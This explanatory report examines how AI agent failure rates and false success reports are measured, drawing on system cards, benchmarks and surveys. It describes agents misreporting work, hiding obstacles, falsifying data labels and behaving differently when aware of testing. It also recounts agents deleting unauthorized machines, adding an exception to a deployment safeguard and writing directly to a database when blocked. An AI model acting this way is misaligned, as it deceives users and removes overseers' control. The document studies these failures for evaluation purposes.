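| No error message or failed test | Nothing about the problem | Error, with no sign of trouble |
| An error message | A wrong explanation, such as an unreliable test | Error, from misread evidence |
| An error message | Nothing about it | Unclear |
| An error message | A correct description of the problem | Misleading report |
| A failed test that the agent then disabled | No legitimate reason for disabling it | Possible concealment |

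The shop's agent belongs in the first row, because all its tests passed. The agent that set an email auto-reply to the text "False" belongs there too, because its tool returned no error and the record looked correct. The agent that searched for a fridge is closest to the second row, although it saw an empty result instead of an error message. It drew a wrong conclusion, and its report matched it. All three agents falsely reported success, but none of these cases is evidence of deception.

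Ivanov and colleagues describe the Odoo results another way, as specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the measured goal but misses the intended one. This can happen without any attempt to mislead, since an agent that has learned to treat code that runs as success may report success whenever its code runs. The description fits the vendor case whether the agent failed to notice the wrong vendors or noticed them and left them out of its report, so it can't distinguish between the two.

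For the unclear row, the investigator can restore the run to the moment before the report and add a neutral request: "List every command that failed and say whether you resolved it." If the agent lists the failure correctly, it could still retrieve the information when it wrote the report. If it can't, the message may have been lost in a long record. The investigator should make the same request in runs where nothing failed, because agents sometimes give the answer a question seems to invite. If the agent reports failures in those runs too, its answers are not reliable evidence of what it could retrieve.

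Even a correct list doesn't explain why the original report omitted the failure. The agent may have summarized badly, or it may have learned that admitting failure lowers its score. In another set of reruns, the investigator can tell the agent in advance that an honest failure is acceptable. If the agent then reports the failure, with everything else unchanged, the expected reward probably influenced the omission. This is stronger evidence of strategic behavior than the omission alone, though a clearer instruction about what to report could have the same effect. To check this, the investigator can ask the agent to report failures without saying how they will affect its score.

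Whether the agent made an honest error or disabled a failing test matters more for choosing a fix than for deciding whether to release the code, which is broken either way. A better test can expose an honest error, but an agent that disables failing tests may disable the new one too, so the team has to put the test where the agent can't change it.

### Training models to admit doubt

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. To do that, the model must be able to tell when it is uncertain. Yona and colleagues argue that training models to confess did not help with factual errors because the models lacked a signal of their own uncertainty.

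Developers can reward accurate confidence directly. Suppose training subtracts the Brier score of each estimate, (*q* − *y*)², from the agent's reward, where *q* is the stated chance of success and *y* is the outcome. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average loss is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term doesn't depend on the confidence the agent states, so the agent loses least by stating *p*. An agent with a 60% chance of success that states 90% loses an extra 0.09 points on average. With such a reward, an agent gains nothing by overstating its confidence.

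This training works only as well as the check that supplies *y*. If a patch counts as successful whenever the visible tests pass, the agent learns to predict whether those tests will pass. The shop's agent could be perfectly calibrated on that measure and still report 99% confidence before locking out the older customers. The training therefore needs checks on the parts of the task that ordinary feedback leaves out.

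Training a model on the facts it lacks is also an unreliable fix. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. For facts about one company's systems, giving the agent access to current documentation is also easier than retraining the model after every change.

Public rankings have begun to give some credit for fewer confident errors. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scores the model at 53 on the company's index of overall ability, 23 points above Google's previous model outside the smaller Flash series. It attributes the gains to fewer hallucinations and better work as an agent. This is some evidence that developers can gain from reducing false statements, but a higher overall score doesn't show that a coding agent will warn about a faulty release.

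Teams that can't train a model can adapt the two-answer safeguard from the SimpleQA experiment by running two agents separately on the same repair, testing both versions on the same cases and sending the work to a person if the results differ. On factual questions, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's right answers by about 7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30. That would be a good trade for a team that fears bad releases, but nobody has shown that it is as good for code, and each task would cost about twice as much. The method also misses errors that both agents share. Two agents at the shop would probably have written different code that gave the same results on every test, because neither test copy contained an old account.

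## Testing a model before release

A team can rerun its own tasks to see how an agent behaves on one kind of work. The company that makes the model can do this on a much larger scale because it has records of what people asked its earlier models to do, and it can give a new model the same requests before release. OpenAI published its version, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the technical details.

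Laboratories also test models on prompts that people wrote, or chose because earlier models handled them badly. These prompts help find severe failures that ordinary users seldom trigger, but they reveal little about how often failures will occur in everyday use. Models can also often recognize that such prompts are tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of finished work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified every SWE-bench record as a test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than it will with customers.

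### How Deployment Simulation works

Suppose a user once asked ChatGPT to check the totals in a price list. OpenAI could reuse that request as follows.

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the old reply and everything after it.
2. The new model answers the message. It might write that it has checked all the totals.
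3. An automatic audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind already on the list, another model counts the cases, following grading instructions that the researchers have fixed in advance. It might look for claims to have checked totals that the model never added up. The share of answers with the fault is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

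Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The accuracy figures for this method therefore apply to chat. OpenAI tested it on coding separately, with less evidence from after release.

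### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 behaviors, from producing prohibited sexual content to deceiving the user about its use of tools. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. But the forecasts included a software correction that OpenAI made after releasing GPT-5.4, so nobody had these exact numbers when deciding whether to release the model.

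OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000. To judge whether that is good, Williams and colleagues compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

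| Behaviors | Number | Simulation was closer |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 11 | 8 |
| Real rate changed less | 9 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 11 |

The simulation did not beat the simple forecast on the overall measure. Past rates are hard to improve on when little has changed, as they were for the agents that estimated their own chances of success. The simulation is more useful for detecting a change. Across three releases, it correctly predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

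The largest error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model misrepresents its work by using its web browser tool to do arithmetic and behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. The model and the requests were the same, so any difference from its real behavior had to come from the simulated surroundings. These surroundings caused most of the largest errors, and without that problem the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

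Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and concluded that the audit would have caught the behavior before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior, so we can't infer from it how many rarer ones the audit would miss.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, and each result depends on the files and services at that moment. OpenAI can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Instead, a second language model simulates the tools. It can use the original run, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It can also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time of that run.

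Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated version of the same run and had to pick the real one. The simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

A simulated result can look real and still be wrong. A tool simulator for the online shop would have had the code but not the accounts from before 2019. If the agent had tried to log in, the simulator would probably have returned a successful login, as the shop's own test copy did. Deployment Simulation would then have missed the fault for the same reason the shop did.

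### GPT-5.6 Sol: better in chat, worse in coding

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will misrepresent completed work in ChatGPT about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, however, Sol carried out seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its employees.

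This was much less apparent in a conventional test, which measures whether a coding agent can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting them 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5, and each model finished the task correctly without overwriting anything 44% of the time.

The system card summarizes several cases from internal use. In one, an employee had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent could not find their names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost, and it stopped when the employee objected. A warning would have been useful earlier, when the agent could not find the names.

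In another case, the agent edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When the user challenged this, the agent found that the script assigned the expected answer instead of computing it. If the monitor's summary is accurate, this was a misleading report rather than an honest mistake.

OpenAI suspects that this happens partly because the model is more persistent when it reasons for longer. The effect can be stronger when the standing instructions emphasize persistence, so a team that tells its agent never to stop until the job is done may be encouraging this behavior.

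### GPT-6 Astra: 34 serious cases in 54,218 tasks

For the next model, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. A monitor model read each run, including the agent's written reasoning, and rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these results:

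| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

The serious cases fell by 53%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69%. None of the cases reached level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

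The second row is closer to developers' usual complaints. OpenAI describes typical low-severity cases as overstated confidence or exaggerated success. About one Astra task in seven had a flag at level 1 or 2, although these flags also cover other behavior. A developer who read only that serious cases occur in 0.063% of tasks would greatly overestimate how reliable the agent's reports are.

In one of Astra's serious cases, a user asked it to make emergency changes and deploy them from a branch (a separate version of the code) that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra added an exception to the deployment script and tried to deploy. In another, a user wanted fake members added to a test workspace. When the normal method was blocked, Astra used an administrator's connection to write them directly into the database. Like the agent that deleted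 the PocketOS database, Astra worked around the restriction instead of asking.

These counts depend on what the monitor can detect, and a model may take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, as Google found after its training accident. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could have made Astra look safer than it is. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

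### Why one model has several failure rates

OpenAI also gives its models tasks designed to tempt them into dishonest or careless behavior. In its "coding deception" test, a grader looks for misleading statements in the model's final report, such as falsely claiming to have finished an action or verified a result. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the task calls for a web search but the search tool doesn't work. Sol failed to mention the failure ten times as often as Astra. Both comparisons used the highest reasoning setting.

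Other tests measure unwanted actions.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or refused access | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious case in simulated internal coding | 0.135% | 0.063% |

All four rows compare the same two models, yet Astra's rate is 19% in the first and 0.063% in the last. Every task in the first row starts just after the agent has met a barrier, and most of the situations have low stakes. The last row covers ordinary work, where barriers are less common, and counts only serious behavior. Calling either figure "Astra's failure rate" would be misleading. But Astra does better in all four comparisons, which is stronger evidence of improvement than any one of them.

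The third row also shows that telling Sol when to pause for approval cut its unintended outcomes by more than half. The same instructions had much less effect on Astra, which already had a low rate.

### GPT-6.2 and unreported obstacles

The improvement did not continue everywhere. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the highlights of the system card that OpenAI published in November. The two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, which OpenAI calls "blocker deception".

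OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the models more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. As with reruns that tell an agent it may admit failure, this suggests that the models could already detect the obstacles but didn't mention them.

The fix is in the harness, so a team that uses the same model in other software may not get it. That team can add its own instruction, such as "List anything that stopped you from doing or checking part of the task." It should also repeat its honesty tests whenever it changes models, because a newer model doesn't always do better on them.

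### An outside test of twelve agents

Companies use different tasks and definitions in their tests, which makes it hard to compare models across companies. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading agents on the same job, which was to review a collection of code or text documents and report on it. The study then compared each agent's report with the record of which files it had opened.

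In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of these, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Roughly half of all runs (0.67 × 0.8, or 53%) therefore ended with an incomplete review and no warning. Agents that overstated how much they had read were almost twice as likely to miss defects planted by the researchers as agents that opened every file.

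The benchmark covers only reviewing, where an agent can skip a file without causing an error, so the 53% figure doesn't apply to coding in general. In reviews, a short program can detect skipped files by comparing the files listed in the request with those the agent opened, without judging the agent's reasoning.

### How many tasks it takes to see a rare failure

Some failures don't appear in tests before release because they are rare. If a failure has rate *p*, the chance of seeing no case of it in *n* test tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula applied to the company surveys. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 53% chance of including no serious failure. If customers then gave the model a million similar tasks, they would see about 630 serious failures.

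| Failure rate per task | Chance that 1,000 tasks show none | Chance that 54,218 tasks show none | Expected cases in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Less than 0.01% | Almost zero | 10,000 |
| 0.063% | 53% | Almost zero | 630 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 58% | 10 |
| 0.00001% | 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.1 |

The figure of 630 is itself an estimate. Because it comes from only 34 cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 430 to 880.

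A test with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If each task fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would produce a clean result at least 5% of the time. For small *p*, that rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tasks, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, nearly five times Astra's. OpenAI found no level 4 cases in 54,218 tasks, so the upper limit is about 0.0055%, or 55 in a million.

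An evaluation in OpenAI's Astra system card shows how a small number of test runs can miss a rare failure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gave two models a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no false labels. Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rate as strong evidence of good behavior, because the model often showed awareness of being tested.

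Comparing two models takes more tasks than finding a single failure. A laboratory needs about 30,000 tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Sol and Astra. Even that is far too few for the rarest failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It relies on deliberately difficult tests for such behavior, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen.

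The limit of 3/*n* also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of real ones. If the online shop had tested a thousand logins with new accounts and seen no failures, it could have concluded that fewer than 0.3% of such logins would fail. But it would have learned nothing about logins with old accounts, no matter how many new accounts it tested.

### When real use differs from the test

A measured rate can depend heavily on whose sessions a study covers. The 1.8% figure for overselling in the public SWE-chat sessions comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which counts only severe cases, where an agent blatantly or harmfully exaggerates what it has achieved. In 3,627 sessions at Transluce itself, the rate was only 0.1%. In one SWE-chat session, an agent that had to convert a set of tests deleted a failing one, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and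 then told the user that it had converted the tests.

The two groups of sessions probably differed in their models, tasks and instructions, so the users may not explain the gap. But a company that had measured only the second group would have expected about one case per thousand sessions, far fewer than the 18 in the first group. OpenAI similarly warns against treating its internal coding results as a direct forecast for customers.

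How often a model shows a behavior can also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of a typical behavior varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI had changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. People may also start giving a more capable model harder work that doesn't appear in past conversations.

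Ordinary benchmarks are further from real use than Deployment Simulation. A SWE-bench task comes with a written problem description and a fixed set of tests. A developer may write only "fix the login error", after a long conversation in which an earlier message ruled out the obvious solution. Deployment Simulation preserves vague requests and long histories because it starts from real conversations. However, it generates only the next turn, so the simulated user never objects, changes the request or notices a mistake. It also doesn't run the agent on the live system, where a repair may work at first and fail later.

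### When the test itself is wrong

A benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is if the tests reject correct solutions. For example, a test may require a particular function name that the task never mentions. If a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and the tests for 100 of them reject every correct solution, a model that solves all 1,000 correctly will score only 90%.

| Tasks the agent really solves | Its score | Recorded failures | Recorded failures that were correct work |
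|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 550 | 50 (9%) |
| 95% | 85.5% | 145 | 95 (66%) |

The tests are equally faulty in both rows, but the faults account for a much larger share of the better agent's recorded failures. Two-thirds of those failures are correct patches that the benchmark marked wrong. If the agent said that those patches worked, a count of false successes would include them even though the agent was right. Before using a strong agent's failures as evidence, someone should read a sample of them and check whether the work was really wrong.

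Model graders also make such errors. OpenAI says that all the level 4 behavior its monitor has flagged in Astra and its predecessors was either flagged by mistake or came from artificial cases written to test the monitor. OpenAI also warns that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than its other graders, so it treats a predicted increase in that category with caution.

### Trying a new model on a team's own past work

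A software team can run a small version of Deployment Simulation before it switches models. The team has an advantage over OpenAI because it can often rebuild its own test environment instead of using another model to simulate what the tools would return.

The team should draw past requests at random, including ones that went well, and restore the code and earlier conversation for each. The old and new models then do the same tasks in a copy of the environment that has no access to production. State checks show which runs succeeded, and a person compares each final report with the result. The team needs to rerun the old model because the copy will differ from the original conditions. If both models do worse in the copy than the old one did in real use, the copy is probably at fault.

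A team that tests a model on 300 past tasks can detect large changes in common problems, such as obstacles the model doesn't report, but it can't rule out rare disasters. Even if the test finds no serious failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a company that ships 6,000 changes in six months could have 60 serious failures. The team therefore still needs backups, narrow permissions and delayed deletion after a clean result.

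People without access to a company's private records can make forecasts from public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check a company's forecasts for chat, but nobody has shown that the method works for coding agents.

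## Weighing the failure rates claimed for agents that do not write code

Agents also answer customers, update sales records and prepare insurance paperwork. The best-known claims about this work are that 95% of generative AI pilots fail, more than 40% of agent projects will be cancelled, and agents fail about 70% of office tasks. Only the 70% figure comes from tasks that agents attempted, and none of the three comes from counting errors in everyday use.

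Suppose a supplier offers the online shop an agent that handles refunds and says it fails 5% of the time. The shop could ask five questions to judge how far to trust that figure.

1. Which tasks did the agent attempt? Refunding an unopened item is easier than settling a dispute over a damaged one.
2. Which system did the tasks, and when? An older model or a different harness may have a very different rate.
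3. What counts as a failure? It could be a wrong refund, a handover to a person or a low customer rating.
4. Who detected the failures? If the supplier counts only complaints, it will miss most customers who received too much money.
5. How many attempts were there? One failure in 20 and 500 in 10,000 are both 5%, but the 95% interval is about 0.1% to 25% for the first and 4.6% to 5.4% for the second.

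The third and fourth questions are enough to show that the three famous claims measure different things.

| Claim | What failure means | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of pilots | No marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit | Users and executives |
| Over 40% of projects | Cancellation by the end of 2027 | Nobody yet, because it is a forecast |
| About 70% of office tasks | A simulated task left incomplete | A scoring program |

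### The 95% of pilots

The first figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology group that works on networks of agents. The group surveyed 153 leaders, held 52 interviews and looked at more than 300 public AI projects.

According to MIT NANDA, 95% of organizations are getting "zero return" from generative AI. The return here is financial, and a tool counted as a success only if users or executives had reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. Software that sorted every invoice correctly would therefore count as a failure if nobody noticed a benefit, and losing some invoices would not rule out success if the software saved enough money.

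Chaney repeats the 95% figure as the share of AI pilots that fail to reach production, but the report's own numbers don't support that. They show that 60% of organizations evaluated custom or vendor-sold AI tools, 20% ran a pilot and 5% reached production. So 75% of the organizations that ran a pilot did not get a tool into production. The 95% figure also counts the 80% of organizations that never ran a pilot. For general chatbots, the report gives a rate of about 83% for going from pilot to implementation.

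The report also gives deployment rates of about 67% for tools built with outside partners and 33% for tools built in-house. The overall rate for any mix of the two must lie between 33% and 67%, far above 5%. Either "deployment" has a looser meaning in these rates, or they come from a different sample than the 5% figure. MIT NANDA describes its pilot figures as "directionally accurate", and says that sample sizes vary and that organizations may define success differently.

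The 95% failure rate is also strange evidence against agents, because it covers custom generative AI tools of all kinds. MIT NANDA attributes the failures to tools that don't remember or learn, and recommends agents as the remedy. It lists its own agent framework among the technologies it expects to matter, so it benefits if the older tools look bad.

### Gartner's forecast of cancellations

In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The deadline is a year away, so nobody can yet say whether the forecast was right.

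A company may cancel a project even though the agent works, for example because each refund costs more to process than before. It may also keep a project whose agent makes mistakes that nobody has noticed. The forecast of cancellations therefore can't be converted into a failure rate. It would be more informative next to the cancellation rate for ordinary software projects, which Gartner's announcement doesn't give.

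In the announcement, Gartner mentions a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025. The poll was about investment, and the 40% is not one of its results. Of those who answered, 19% said their organization had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% had invested conservatively, 8% had not invested, and the other 31% were waiting or unsure. Gartner does not explain how it got from these answers to 40%.

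Some of the cancelled projects may not involve agents. Gartner estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling "agentic" products offer actual agents, while others have renamed chatbots and older automation software.

A later survey did ask about agents that companies were using or trying out. Gartner (2025) reported in October that 45% of marketing-technology leaders with agents in pilots or production said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. This figure measures performance against vendors' promises, so it would fall if vendors promised less, even if the agents made just as many mistakes.

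### The 70% of office tasks

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a simulated small software company. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks on its own, and people have turned this into the claim that agents fail at 70% of office work.

The tasks include writing code and running programs, so the result can't show how agents perform outside coding. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on the same benchmark, describes the original set-up, in which agents use project-management software, a code-hosting service, a chat program and shared files, and can message colleagues played by language models. A script checks each task at several points and gives partial credit. If an agent collected the right figures from three colleagues but saved the report in the wrong folder, it would earn some credit, but the task would still count toward the 70% failure rate.

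*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), from the software company Salesforce, is a better test of work outside coding. Its tasks come from customer relationship management, which involves managing a business's records of its customers and sales. Leading agents succeeded in about 58% of tasks when they received the whole request at once, but only about 35% when they had to obtain information over several turns of conversation. The best agents succeeded in more than 83% of the tasks that involved carrying out set workflows.

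A writer could therefore cite a failure rate of 17%, 42% or 65% from the same paper. The 65% is the most relevant to the shop's refund agent, which would have to ask customers for missing details, but it describes models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The agents also showed little awareness of confidentiality. Prompts that improved this often made them worse at the task, so the failure rate could be even higher for an agent that must also protect customers' data.

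Publication dates can make these scores look newer than they are. *ERPBench* (2026), a later benchmark for business decisions, cites the CRMArena-Pro paper as a 2026 journal article, although the scores above date from May 2025. Newer scores on either benchmark are hard to find, so both figures are best treated as historical.

Results on other benchmarks suggest that current agents would do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate ordinary computer programs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long per task.

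High scores on public tests also call for some caution. Mercor, a company that sells data for training and testing models, extended a public benchmark of professional tasks with new tasks covering 44 occupations. Every model it lists scored lower on the extended version.

| Model | Public benchmark | Mercor's version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
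| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

The new tasks may be harder, but difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public benchmark and the highest on Mercor's. Some models may have learned from the public tasks or very similar ones. Mercor profits from the belief that public tests are unreliable, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

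The choice of tasks can push the rate just as far the other way. A 2026 University of California, Berkeley study found that popular models, including one from the GPT-5.5 generation, scored below 25% on professional tasks. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* reports that they averaged 2.6% on the hardest ones.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, it contains 240 real freelance projects from Upwork in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

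When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, a figure people still cite. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The 15.8% rate equals 38 of the 240 projects, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 21%. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects.

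The rise is due partly to better models and partly to how the July tests were run. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was usually $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A company that uses Fable 5 without a reviewer, or on a smaller budget, should expect a lower success rate.

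Fable 5's 84% failure rate comes from long, often visual projects, and it counts work that falls slightly short of a paid professional's the same as useless work, so it would be misleading to say that Fable 5 "fails 84% of the time". The rate also doesn't measure whether the agent warned the client. The Center for AI Safety observes only in general terms that agents tend to be "overly optimistic about their own output". In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to produce realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it used an image generator to make the attractive picture it delivered. A client would have discovered this only by opening the 3D file.

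The Center also tried an automatic judge that could open the files, which it had adjusted to match human decisions about earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, about 65% of its acceptances were wrong. A published rate based on such a judge could make the newest agents look two or three times as successful as they are.

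### Epoch AI's own work

The research institute Epoch AI tested agents on jobs its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task, without human help.

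Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work, but that a manager would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision. The failure rate for the same work is therefore 35% when measured by requirement and 100% when measured by finished task.

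With only 11 tasks, the 100% failure rate is imprecise. An agent that could produce acceptable work on 24% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 11. The choice of tasks also pushes the rate up. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an organization keeps removing the tasks that agents can do, its test will show a high failure rate however much the agents improve.

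In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. From Hong and colleagues' description, it seems to have misread the evidence rather than concealed the problem. A manager who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

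Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks in November, and none met the standard for employees.

Even these tests leave out part of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee also has to work out what the task is, find the right people to ask and notice when plans change. That could make the failure rate higher in a whole job than in the benchmark. But companies rarely leave an agent alone for a whole project, and a person who corrects it early may prevent many of these failures.

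### What successful companies do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is the best source on agents in actual use. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and focused on 86 whose agents were in production or a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and 6 with pilots. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields.

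The study describes how teams control failures but gives no failure rate. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the order of work in advance. An agent that prepares insurance approvals, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Some teams don't let their agents change anything, so the worst an agent can do is write a bad report.

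According to the study's abstract, 74% of the systems depend primarily on human evaluation. That figure comes from 31 answers, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 86%, while the 68% comes from 60 answers. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% chose an LLM judge and 42% chose fixed rules. The 74% therefore shows how many teams use human evaluation, but not how many rely on it primarily.

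The sample limits the study more than these details do. Pan and colleagues set out to learn from "successful real-world systems", began with teams they knew, and could interview only people whose employers allowed it. The 2026 conference version of *Measuring Agents in Production* makes the selection clearer by giving its survey sample as the 86 deployed systems rather than the 306 respondents.

A study of only successful systems can't show what made them succeed. Suppose 680 companies limit their agents to ten steps and 320 don't, and 10% of each group reach production. A researcher who studies only those 100 companies will find that 68% use short runs, although the limit made no difference. To learn whether the limit helps, the researcher would also need data on the 900 that didn't reach production. Pan and colleagues do report that research prototypes take many more steps than deployed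 agents, which suggests that teams shorten the runs as they approach production. The teams may be right to do so, but this finding doesn't measure how many failures they avoid.

### Why long jobs don't have to fail

One common argument for short runs is that errors add up. Debnath illustrated this to Chaney with a calculation in which a 10% chance of error at each of seven steps leaves a 48% chance of success. But nobody measured the 10%, and the result depends heavily on how errors are spread and whether the agent can correct them.

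If an agent makes an error in 10% of runs at each of seven steps, and any error spoils the run, its success rate for the whole job can be anywhere from 30% to 90%. It is 90% if all the errors fall in the same tenth of runs, 30% if no run has more than one error, and 48% if the errors are independent.

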